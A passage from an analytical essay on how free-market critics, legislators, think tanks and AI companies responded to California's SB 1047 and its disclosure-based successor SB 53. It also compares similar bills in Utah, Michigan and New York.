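Democrats who had opposed SB 1047 shifted more than Republicans who had opposed it. Four of the seven Democrats who voted against SB 1047 were still members when SB 53 came to a vote. Jacqui Irwin, Cottie Petrie-Norris and Avelino Valencia voted for SB 53, and Jasmeet Bains did not vote. If SB 53's milder text explains these changes, it had more effect on Democrats than on Republicans, who are more likely to be free-market critics.

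An earlier committee vote also makes it hard to attribute former opponents' support for SB 53 to the absence of audits. On 16 July 2025 the Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill with the July amendments, which included an audit requirement. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025), three former opponents, Dixon, Irwin and Petrie-Norris, voted aye. They were therefore willing to advance a stricter bill than the one that became law. Members sometimes vote a bill out of committee to keep negotiations going, so these votes do not prove that the three would have accepted audits in the final text.

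The three other Republicans on the committee, Carl DeMaio, Alexandra Macedo and Joe Patterson, did not vote in July. DeMaio and Macedo later voted against the milder final bill on the floor, and Patterson again did not vote.

### The nine Republicans who did not vote

More Republicans declined to vote on SB 53 than voted either way. They may have disliked the bill but wanted to avoid a fight over it, in which case Republican opposition was wider than the seven votes against it. Or they may have had no strong objection, which would mean that many Republicans were willing to tolerate the bill.

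The nine members who did not vote on SB 53 had all voted for a gambling bill, SB 451, immediately before it, according to California State Assembly records. They had therefore probably not left for the day, and most seem to have chosen not to vote on SB 53, though a member can leave the chamber for a few minutes for many reasons.

Many Republicans also abstained on other contested bills that night. On SB 48, a bill about educational equity, five Republicans voted aye, three voted no and twelve did not vote. Abstaining was evidently a common way for them to avoid taking a side, and not only on disclosure or AI.

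The four returning members who had not voted on SB 1047, Phillip Chen, Heath Flora, James Gallagher and Tom Lackey, did not vote on SB 53 either, even though it replaced a safety standard with disclosure. They are therefore especially hard to count as converts.

The four who moved from no to not voting are better evidence that opposition softened. But legislators may miss a vote without having doubts about the bill. Tina McKinnor, a Democrat, voted for SB 1047 and supported SB 53 in committee in July, but did not vote on SB 53 on the floor. She had also missed the vote on the gambling bill, so it is more likely that she was absent than that she had changed her mind.

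### The Senate in May and September 2025

All ten Republican senators voted for SB 53 in May 2025, when it contained only whistleblower protection and the plan for CalCompute. The Senate Governmental Organization Committee's analysis of that version listed no registered opponents. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee had recommended the bill for the consent calendar, which is reserved for uncontroversial measures, and both Republicans who voted were in favor of the recommendation.

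The May vote is evidence only about the law's whistleblower protections and the CalCompute cluster. Republican senators accepted the protections, which a strict defender of free contract could have opposed. They also accepted CalCompute, so the cluster alone is less likely to explain later Republican opposition. However, the bill did not fund the cluster, so they gave up little by accepting it.

The disclosure duties were added to the bill in July, and the bill returned to the Senate in September with the Assembly's amendments. This time eight senators voted no and three did not vote. Only three senators had missed the May vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no had voted aye in May.

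The vote totals do not show the party of the eight senators who voted against the final bill, but the Senate had 30 Democrats and ten Republicans. If no Democrat voted no, as none did in the Assembly, then eight Republicans opposed the bill and at most two supported it. If any Democrats voted no, fewer Republicans opposed it and more may have supported it.

Adding disclosure may have lost the bill its Republican support, which would be awkward for advocates who regard disclosure as the part free-market critics can accept. The history of SB 1047 makes this explanation less certain, because opposition to that bill also grew late in the year without the addition of a new kind of regulation. Votes against it in the Senate rose from one in May to nine at the end of the session, although Wiener had proposed safety duties for developers from the start.

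Opposition in the Assembly's committees grew in a similar way in both years:

| Stage in the Assembly | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First committee | 8–0 | 12–0 |
| Second committee | 9–1 | 10–0 |
| Appropriations committee | 11–3 | 11–1 |
| Privacy committee, second hearing | None | 12–1 |
| Floor | 48–16 | 59–7 |

The first Assembly committee to hear SB 53 voted on 1 July, a week before Wiener added the disclosure duties. Nobody voted no then or in the second vote, when the bill included those duties. Opponents appeared only at the end of August, after the bill had become stricter and companies had had time to organise against it.

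The two final Senate votes offer little support for the claim, since nine senators opposed the stricter bill and eight opposed the milder one. The 2024 election also changed the Senate's membership, so these totals cannot show whether individual senators had softened their positions.

### What Republicans said about SB 53

Two Republicans questioned Wiener when the privacy committee reconsidered the bill on 11 September, the day before the Assembly vote. The transcript is in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

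Dixon, the committee's vice chair, first asked how legislators could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener replied that a disaster would provoke a stronger government reaction and harm innovation more. He called SB 53 "very light touch" and stressed that companies could redact trade secrets. Advocates of disclosure make a similar case to free-market critics.

Dixon then asked what disasters the bill was meant to prevent, and whether malicious people would obey it. She worried that dangerous actors could escape attention because their revenue was under $500 million. Her objection implies that the law covered too few people, much as Newsom had argued when he vetoed SB 1047. Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same burden on a startup as on Google or Meta, and that smaller developers would still have some duties.

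Her last question was why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them. The question suggests that she was looking to companies for guidance on the bill's costs. That is reasonable for a legislator, but it is different from judging the bill by free-market principles.

Joe Patterson asked how California could apply the law to developers outside the state. Wiener said it covered anyone doing business there, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. He added that he would prefer a single federal rule but did not expect Congress to pass one.

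Neither Republican mentioned fraud, compelled speech or a company's right to keep information private. Neither said that a duty to disclose was more acceptable than a safety standard. Dixon's question about innovation came closest to a free-market argument, and it could be asked about almost any regulation.

The committee approved the bill 12–1. The committee had 11 Democrats in July, so if its membership had not changed, at least one Republican must have voted for the bill. Dixon voted for it on the floor the next day. Wiener's answers may have reassured her, but they cannot explain why she first supported the disclosure duties, because she had already supported them in July.

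### Other reasons for the votes

Governor Newsom's part in the negotiations probably explains much of the Democratic shift. At the September hearing, Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the latest amendments came from talks with Newsom's administration, companies and other interested groups. Wiener also said he had worked with the administration. Democrats could reasonably expect Newsom, a fellow Democrat, to sign the resulting bill.

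Republicans had less reason to please Newsom, but some may still have thought a no vote was pointless because they expected him to sign. That would fit the number who abstained, though nothing they said at the hearing confirms it.

Party discipline is a weaker explanation. If Republican leaders wanted a united vote on either AI bill, they did not get one. Assembly Republicans split three ways on SB 53, but on the same night all 20 of them voted against SB 63, a transport bill that Wiener had also written. In 2024, Assembly Republicans divided over SB 1047 on the same day that all 17 of them opposed another transport bill, SB 1216.

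This comparison supports the weak claim slightly, because Republicans objected less to SB 53 than to an ordinary partisan bill. But the same was true of SB 1047, so Republicans were already divided over frontier AI before Wiener turned to disclosure.

The effect of lobbying on the votes is harder to separate from that of the bill's contents. By 9 September, the Senate floor analysis listed eight business and industry groups against SB 53, up from none in March. The groups organised after amendments added duties that would cost their members money. Legislators may have responded to the duties, the lobbying or both, and the roll calls cannot show how much each mattered.

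### What a party label can show

Party affiliation is the only clue to a legislator's ideology in a roll call. Being a Republican gives some indication of a legislator's likely view of regulation, but it is weak evidence of free-market belief on these votes, because Republicans split on both bills and some were willing to regulate technology companies.

On the day of the SB 1047 vote, all 17 Assembly Republicans voted for SB 918, a bill regulating social media platforms. Sixteen also voted for AB 2426, and the other did not vote. AB 2426 stops online sellers from advertising that customers can "buy" digital goods, such as films or games, when they will receive only a licence, unless the seller makes that clear.

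AB 2426 is much closer to ordinary fraud law than SB 53. It concerns a specific sale, a claim that could mislead the buyer and a fact that the seller can state in a sentence. Its 76–0 vote fits the idea that politicians of all kinds accept disclosure when it corrects a misleading offer. SB 53 requires developers to write and follow a policy on uncertain dangers, mostly to people who are not their customers, and it drew far less Republican support. The bills differ in many other ways, including how much they cost companies and how hard those companies fought them, so the gap in support cannot be attributed to the type of disclosure alone.

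Individual votes are also hard to interpret. Dixon cast the only vote against AB 154, a bill on greenhouse gases, on the same night she voted for SB 53. She was willing to vote alone, so it is unlikely that she supported SB 53 just to go along with the majority. But her votes do not establish that she saw SB 53 as a rule against fraud, or that she would describe herself as a free-market thinker.

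## What free-market writers, companies and trade groups said

Writers and think tanks usually give reasons for their positions, so their statements explain better than roll calls why free-market critics accept or reject a disclosure law. No free-market think tank registered support for SB 53 before the legislature passed it on 13 September 2025. Dean Ball, who had proposed his own disclosure rules eleven months earlier, came closest to endorsing it. The Reason Foundation gave the law qualified approval after Newsom signed it, while a columnist at the R Street Institute criticised it.

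### The official lists

The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) listed almost 50 supporters of SB 53 and eight opponents as of 9 September, four days before the final vote. The supporters included AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, several labour unions, the California Democratic Party, the University of California and a few startups. The opponents all represent businesses: the Business Software Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Consumer Technology Association, the Insights Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechNet. Neither list included a free-market think tank.

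The lists are only a rough record. Chamber of Progress is missing from the list of opponents, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed the group's letter as the case against the bill. Part of that letter objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final text. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the early September amendments, so groups on the same list may have been objecting to different drafts.

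A press release gives a further hint that free-market support was scarce. After the vote, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *What They Are Saying*, a collection of praise from AI researchers, startup founders, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network. The release twice described the vote as bipartisan but included no endorsement from a free-market body, though one would have helped persuade Newsom that the bill was moderate.

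### How SB 53 answered the 2024 objections

The letter against SB 1047 by Nelson and colleagues is the best statement of what organised free-market critics wanted in 2024. Its signatories included Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Adam Thierer of R Street, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics. They asked legislators to change the bill substantially or withdraw it. The table compares their main objections with the law California enacted a year later.

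| Objection to SB 1047 in June 2024 | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Before training, developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model, and they could be liable for other people's actions | No guarantee, and no new liability for harm |
| Companies would pay fees to fund a new regulator | No fees and no new regulator |
| Officials would inspect companies' finances to find out what a model cost to train | Training cost does not matter, though annual revenue does |
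| A company would stay regulated while a rival could soon train a similar model below the threshold | Partly remains, because the computing threshold is fixed |
| Precaution and liability together would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier | No ban on releasing a model, and no duty to control other people's copies |

Before the final vote on SB 1047, Wiener addressed some of these complaints by dropping the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, though he kept a board to oversee the rules. SB 53 addressed most of the rest. None of the signatories' organisations registered against SB 53, which fits the weak claim that disclosure reduces free-market opposition. None registered in favour either, though they had offered in 2024 to help find a better approach.

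SB 53, a milder bill, met only some of the other objections to SB 1047. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, had objected to liability for how people use a model and to mandatory "kill switches". SB 53 has neither, and NetChoice was not among its registered opponents. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, had complained of vague definitions and of standards that were impossible to meet before release. According to The Cannon Online's *The California Approach*, it also disliked the state's involvement in AI for the sake of "fostering equitable innovation". That was a stated purpose of CalCompute, which SB 53 kept.

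The Cato Institute answered SB 1047 with an article called "Words to Fear", one of the responses in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*. The rest of the article's title mocks a state government's offer to help with AI risk, which suggests an objection to any state involvement. A June 2025 Cato policy analysis likewise urged state and local governments to look at their existing regulatory tools before adding more. A critic with that view has no reason to welcome a disclosure law merely because it is lighter than SB 1047.

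### Dean Ball's position

Ball opposed SB 1047 over liability while he was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* cites an article in which he imagined a criminal using a model such as ChatGPT to break into a city's wastewater plant, and asked what blame its developer should bear. He and two co-authors also drafted a federal bill to override state laws of this kind, according to From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

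On 15 October 2024, sixteen days after the veto, Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. They still disagreed about SB 1047, but both wanted the public to know more about what AI companies were building. The article made four proposals, each of which could be required by law or adopted voluntarily. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball joined the following year, republished it.

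| Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal | Nearest rule in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines it | None |
| Publish the goals and principles that a developer trains its models to follow | None |
| Publish a safety case: the developer's reasons for thinking that a model will not cause a catastrophe | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
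| Protect whistleblowers, starting from the text of SB 1047 | Narrower protection, which leaves out contractors |

In several respects, this free-market writer had asked for more disclosure than SB 53 requires. The first proposal would cover unreleased models, although the government could publish the information without naming the company. Companies would disclose that a model had a capability but not how they achieved it, which would protect trade secrets.

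The two writers argued that leading companies had stopped publishing much of their research, and that citizens could not debate AI policy without knowing what the companies had built. They did not compare this silence to fraud. An uninformed public might pass harmful laws or fail to pass necessary ones. They also thought transparency could do less harm than other rules and was more likely to win wide support. A libertarian who distrusts legislators can accept this argument, because it treats disclosure partly as protection against bad regulation.

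Ball then worked for the White House until mid-August 2025 and could not comment on state bills while there. In early September, before the legislature voted, he told Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* that he was about 75 percent confident SB 53 would become law that month. He doubted that the bill would ease most people's worries about AI, since few would trust companies more because of "mandatory disclosures about how they mitigate biorisk", but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

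Ball praised the bill more warmly after the vote. While it was on Newsom's desk, he called it a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. After Newsom signed it, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Turning a Blind Eye* that the law was not very harmful, was good in many ways, and was arguably among the lightest of the eight AI bills Newsom signed that session.

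Ball described SB 53 as worthwhile but did not ask legislators to adopt it, so his position falls just short of an endorsement before passage. He is still the best evidence that disclosure can win over free-market critics, since he gave disclosure as his reason and did so before the bill existed. The bill therefore did not change his mind, and Wiener moved towards a position Ball already held.

In the same essay, Ball also criticized "techno-libertarians" for fighting SB 53 while ignoring AB 325, a California law on pricing software. He read its definition of a pricing algorithm as broad enough to cover a business that keeps competitors' prices in a spreadsheet, with criminal penalties of up to three years in prison. He argued that each of the two camps in AI policy had come to oppose whatever the other supported. If he is right, some free-market critics fought SB 53 because AI safety groups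 wanted it, and a less demanding bill would not have changed their minds.

### The Reason Foundation and R Street

After Newsom signed SB 53, the Reason Foundation published a commentary calling it "a better first step" than SB 1047. The commentary described SB 1047 as heavy-handed and praised California for choosing disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release. The foundation's reasons were similar to the working group's. It said that there were no agreed standards yet for dangerous AI behaviour, and that reports could provide evidence for better rules.

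One of the commentary's two main concerns about the law itself was that the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, due even if nothing has changed, could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless officials analysed them.

The other worry was that the computing threshold would become outdated. The commentary cites an estimate that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in four years, or about 1.25 × 10^25, and would fall outside the law. The Reason Foundation wanted California to keep updating the definition, an unusual request from a libertarian organisation because it would cover developers that a fixed threshold would exempt.

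The commentary approved of SB 53, preferred it to a stricter bill, and suggested that other states could use it as a model. But it appeared after SB 53 had passed, and it ended with a warning that a failure of disclosure might push legislators "toward heavier tools".

R Street had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. A writer in Reason, the libertarian magazine, doubted that California's legislators understood AI well enough to prevent unknown harms. That doubt does not necessarily count against disclosure, since Ball and Kokotajlo started from the same lack of understanding and concluded that the public needed more information.

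The R Street Institute's column on the 2025 laws, *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, was less friendly to SB 53 than the Reason Foundation was. It warned that detailed reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and burden companies with compliance work. The columnist then revealed that ChatGPT had largely written those paragraphs, though he could not "take issue with its summary". He thought government should regulate AI as little as possible and preferred a federal approach over separate state laws. But he called most of the session's AI laws "manageable for the industry", and his sharpest criticism was of a bill on children's use of chatbots, which Newsom had vetoed.

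The column also quotes Thierer, who had told the House of Representatives a month earlier that states were importing European rules that were "both preemptive and precautionary in character". Precaution was also the first complaint in the 2024 letter he signed. In the testimony the column quotes, he discussed state AI laws as a group and did not distinguish disclosure from safety standards.

### What AI companies did

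Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The company endorsed the bill days before the vote and had been more cautious about SB 1047. Its letter to legislators contrasted disclosure with the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates". The letter also mentioned the confidential summaries that the September amendments introduced, so Anthropic was supporting the narrowed bill, from which legislators had already dropped the audits.

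Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and told legislators that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other developers already did. This endorsement isn't free-market opinion, because a company can want its competitors to keep publishing safety policies whether or not it believes in limited government.

On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer reports that Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and that he suspected it simply wanted fewer bills. OpenAI also warned legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to the state's environmental review law, according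 to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* notes that OpenAI signalled its opposition to California's plans without naming SB 53.

Meta began to speak well of SB 53 after the legislature passed it but before Newsom signed it. A spokesman told TechCrunch that the bill was a step towards balanced regulation but had room for improvement. Meta had less reason to fight by then, since only Newsom's decision remained and he had helped to negotiate the text.

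Meanwhile, parts of the industry were backing political funds to elect candidates friendly to it. Meta set up Meta California, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed Leading the Future. Industry Insider's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* counted Meta and OpenAI among SB 53's most vocal opponents and linked these funds to a late campaign against the bill. SB 53 was only one of the bills that the funds' backers disliked, however.

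### Trade groups and investors

The opponents' complaints changed more than their positions did between SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress complained mainly that SB 1047's liability rules would hurt startups, and some opponents suggested that developers could go to prison for other people's misuse of a model. Against SB 53, companies and trade groups complained about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Transformer reports that this time they complained mostly in private meetings with Wiener's staff. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said some of them were "just never going to be happy".

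A change of argument does not prove bad faith, because a new bill can have new faults. But these groups kept opposing the bill after winning large concessions, including the removal of the audits and a much lower maximum penalty. For *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the San Francisco Public Press obtained letters in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower clauses, which legislators then rewrote. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet thanked Wiener for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further.

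People at Andreessen Horowitz disagreed about SB 53. Martin Casado, one of the firm's investors, was among the three critics of SB 1047 who praised it. But after Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, attacked the law because he thought other states would follow.

The firm's lawyers and policy staff had set out the principle behind that view eleven days before the final vote. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) wanted states to punish harmful uses of AI, including fraud, and to leave rules for AI development to Congress. They objected to state laws that force developers to publish their safety practices, and used New York's RAISE Act as a main example. They could accept fraud laws and still reject a duty to disclose because they distinguished between harmful conduct inside a state and a national market, so likening disclosure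 to fraud law does not answer their objection.

### A patchwork of state laws

The most common objection to SB 53 was that companies would face different rules in each state. McCune feared "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes" that startups could not afford to follow. Project Liberty (2025), a nonprofit that works on technology policy, reported that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. Most of these had nothing to do with frontier models.

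The frontier bills also differed in detail. The Reason Foundation pointed out that New York's bill used both training costs and computing power to decide which models to cover, while a Michigan bill used only spending. New York's legislature had voted to require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allowed 15 days, so a company subject to both laws would need to track two deadlines. The legislature had also voted for first-violation penalties ten times as high as California's.

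Perault and Ramaswamy added a constitutional argument. The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from placing burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2023, when it upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs. The majority noted that farmers could follow the rule everywhere, keep separate herds or stop selling in California. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that small AI developers have fewer options, because they can't easily keep a model out of one state or pass the cost to customers.

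Disclosure laws are, however, among the easiest state laws to comply with in several states at once. A developer that must publish a safety policy in three states can write one document that satisfies the strictest of them, whereas three conflicting safety standards might require three versions of a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the same four basic measures in state bills and foreign rules, including writing a safety framework and publishing it. SB 53 also lets California accept an equivalent federal system for reporting incidents.

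This objection is about which government should act, so a critic who makes it can consistently support a federal disclosure law. Ball did so when he offered one in exchange for a three-year limit on new state AI laws. Critics who also oppose federal rules are using the patchwork to argue against disclosure without having to criticise disclosure itself.

### Cost

Chamber of Progress argued that SB 53 required an impractical amount of planning for speculative dangers and would take money and staff away from useful work. Perault and Ramaswamy made the same point about small developers, many of which have no in-house lawyer. They cited a study of Europe's privacy law that found profits fell by 12 percent at small companies and by less than 5 percent at large ones.

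In Cato's analysis, the cost of a rule also includes opportunity cost, the value of whatever people give up when they choose something else. Cato therefore counts the products that nobody develops because of the rule. Such losses may be real, but nobody can observe them, so neither side can easily test the claim.

SB 53 addresses the objection about small companies better than the general objection. A startup that never trains a model above the computing threshold has no obligations under the law. The full framework requirement applies to companies that can afford it, and most of them already had a framework. Ball defended his own federal bill the same way in Hyperdimensional, arguing that a carefully written disclosure rule would not be a major burden on some of the richest businesses in history.

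But if complying with the law costs little because companies already do what it requires, the law also produces less new information. The law's first year is a better guide to compliance costs than any of these forecasts.

### Exposure of trade secrets

Chamber of Progress warned that transparency reports could reveal a developer's plans to competitors and a model's weaknesses to criminals. SB 53 lets developers redact the reports but requires them to describe what they removed and why, and the group said even that description might reveal sensitive information.

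The law largely addresses this complaint, because a developer can redact without advance permission and can keep its description vague where more detail would reveal the secret.

SB 53 allows so much secrecy that a developer could redact embarrassing results along with genuine trade secrets, and an outsider would struggle to tell the difference. The developer must keep the full text, which would help the Attorney General if a case arose but doesn't help an ordinary reader. Free-market critics' trade-secret objection is stronger against California's training-data law, which requires developers to describe the data used to build a product, than against SB 53, which requires them to describe how they manage danger.

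### A first step to stricter rules

Three days before the legislature's final vote, Albergotti reported that AI companies opposed the bill as the start of a slippery slope. OpenAI expressed this fear by comparing the bill to the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970. When Governor Ronald Reagan signed that law, it seemed to impose a simple duty to consider the environment before building. It later led to long court battles that delayed housing and other projects.

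Two differences weaken the comparison between SB 53 and CEQA. Opponents of a building project can sue under CEQA, whereas only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. SB 53 also doesn't make a company wait for an official decision.

The broader fear has better support, much of it from people who favoured the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) called the law "a first step" and faulted it for lacking verification. It quoted Newsom's judgement that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly described the company's plan for disclosure rules as "a practical first step" that could help policymakers decide whether to regulate further. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which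 called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block risky training.

According to *Guide to SB 1047*, Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that a new regulator under SB 1047 would go looking for things to regulate. SB 53 removed that danger by creating no regulator and giving no official the power to widen its scope. Any stricter rule needs a new vote in the legislature, where critics can oppose it.

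That is a good reply to the fear that officials will expand the rules, but not to the fear that legislators will. Disclosure might show that the risks are smaller than people thought, which would weaken the case for stricter rules, but it could also reveal something alarming. Critics who oppose stricter rules whatever the evidence therefore have good reason to resist collecting it, while those who would accept such rules if the danger proved real have less reason to object.

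### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

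Anthropic's letter to legislators partly supports the charge. The company already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so SB 53 would cost it little, and it wanted the law to hold competitors to the same standard. Perault and Ramaswamy argued more generally that rules about process favour established companies that already have large compliance teams.

SB 53 does not fit the charge well. A company trying to keep out newcomers would want the rules to cover them, but the law's heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million. OpenAI and Meta resisted the bill. The lobbying that looks most like an attempt to burden newcomers came from the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet complained that it left out small developers with powerful models.

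The charge is still plausible in a narrower form, since Anthropic might gain an advantage over large competitors that had spent less on safety. But a company can profit from a good rule, so its motive does not settle whether the rule is worth having. The better test for a free-market critic is whether the law makes it harder to enter the market, and SB 53 makes it only slightly harder for a new company.

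Some critics made the opposite complaint. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted*, argued that the industry had defeated SB 1047 and obtained a weak substitute that required no safety testing. This argument also describes regulatory capture, but it implies that the law requires too little of large companies, and the usual remedy for that would be stricter regulation.

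Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks used the phrase again in late 2026, against Amodei's plan for outside testing and power over training. That plan is much closer to a licence than to SB 53, so his second attack shows little about disclosure laws. His first, however, shows that Anthropic's support could make even a light law suspect to people who distrusted the company.

### Who moved between the bills

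Among free-market critics, only Ball and the Reason Foundation said clearly that they preferred SB 53, and most of their praise came after the legislature had voted. Most of the think tanks that had signed letters against SB 1047 said nothing about SB 53. Companies changed their positions more visibly, but their reasons may have had little to do with principle. In the table, "not registered" means absent from the official lists of September 2025.

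| Person or body | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free-market critics** | | | |
| Dean Ball | Opposed | Thought it worth doing before passage; praised it afterwards | Clear, though he had favoured disclosure since 2024 |
| Reason Foundation | Called it heavy-handed | Qualified approval after signature | Prefers SB 53 |
| R Street Institute | Asked for a veto | Not registered; critical column after signature | From opposition to criticism |
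| Abundance Institute, ALEC Action, Competitive Enterprise Institute | Staff signed a letter against it | Not registered | From opposition to silence |
| Cato Institute | Published a critical article | Not registered | Unclear |
| **Investors and trade groups** | | | |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | One investor praised it; the firm's head of government affairs attacked it after signature | Mixed |
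| California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA, TechNet | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Slight |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | None |
| NetChoice | Opposed | Not registered | From opposition to silence |
| **AI developers** | | | |
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsed before passage | Warmer |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it; approved after passage | Came after the vote |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it; approved after signature | Came after the signature |

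## Whether disclosure bills won support in other legislatures

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier disclosure laws, all have Democratic legislatures. Republicans sponsored similar bills in Utah and Michigan, though none did in California. Neither the Utah nor the Michigan bill is known to have reached a final vote. Republicans in Congress have mostly offered a federal disclosure requirement for developers in exchange for ending states' power to impose their own.

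Free-market critics may oppose a state disclosure bill because they dislike its other requirements, or because they think only Congress should regulate a national market. The failure of such a bill therefore does not prove that they reject disclosure.

| | Utah HB 286 | Michigan HB 4668 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party in control | Republican | Republican House, Democratic Senate | Democratic |
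| Sponsors | Doug Fiefia and Michael McKell, Republicans | Sarah Lightner, Republican | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, Democrats |
| Main duties | Publish and follow plans for public safety and child protection; summarise risk assessments; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow safety protocols; assess risks; hire outside auditors; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow reasonable safety protocols; report incidents |
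| Votes | Unanimous in a House committee | Cleared a House committee | Passed with support from both parties |
| Outcome | Set aside in the House | No floor vote by mid-2026 | Became law, with amendments |

### Utah

Utah is the best test outside California because Republicans control its legislature and its bill, HB 286, was similar to SB 53. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), HB 286 would have required developers of certain AI models to write, follow and publish plans for public safety and child protection, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

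Conservatives defended HB 286 on free-market grounds. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), stressed that the bill created no new agency, left technical design to companies and gave private lawyers no new right to sue.

A Utah House committee unanimously backed HB 286, according to Utah News Dispatch. On 12 February 2026, the White House office that deals with state governments sent Utah a memo about the bill. In the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), the office argued only that the administration was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable" bill that went against its AI agenda. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the memo went to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the state Senate.

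Days later the bill came up for debate in the House. Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader, moved to "circle" it, Utah's term for setting a bill aside, and it never received a final vote (Utah Public Radio, 2026). The timing suggests that Republicans who could accept the bill on its merits did not want to defy a Republican president over it.

The White House's specific objection is harder to establish. The child-protection plans are an unlikely cause because, as the law firm Mintz (2026) points out, Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws had hinted at sparing state rules on child safety. The remaining possibilities are that the White House objected to the safety disclosures themselves or to a state imposing them. The word "unfixable" implies that no amendment would have helped, but it could reflect opposition either to any state rules on frontier AI or to any mandatory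 disclosure.

Utah's legislators did not oppose state AI laws in general. Utah News Dispatch reports that bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing after HB 286 stalled.

In arguing for the bill, Fiefia told the House about a teenager's suicide, which he blamed partly on a chatbot. He said the developer had rushed the product out ahead of a competitor and ignored its own safety protocols. His case had little to do with catastrophic risk. His complaint was that the developer had broken a commitment, so it supports the duty to follow a plan more directly than the duty to publish one.

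### Michigan

Michigan's bill went beyond disclosure. Representative Lightner introduced HB 4668 on 24 June 2025. Its stated purpose, in the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), is to require large developers to manage the "critical risks" of foundation models. The House Fiscal Agency's official analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), notes that the bill would also create new grounds for civil lawsuits, which Utah's sponsors had avoided doing.

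The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, opposed the bill. It called requirements such as risk assessments, outside audits and published safety protocols burdensome, and predicted that developers would leave the state, probably for China or other Asian economies. None of the leading American developers has its headquarters in Michigan, so the prediction is hard to take literally. But the same reasoning would apply to a federal law, since a developer determined to escape regulation by moving to China would have even more reason to go if Congress imposed the same duties nationwide.

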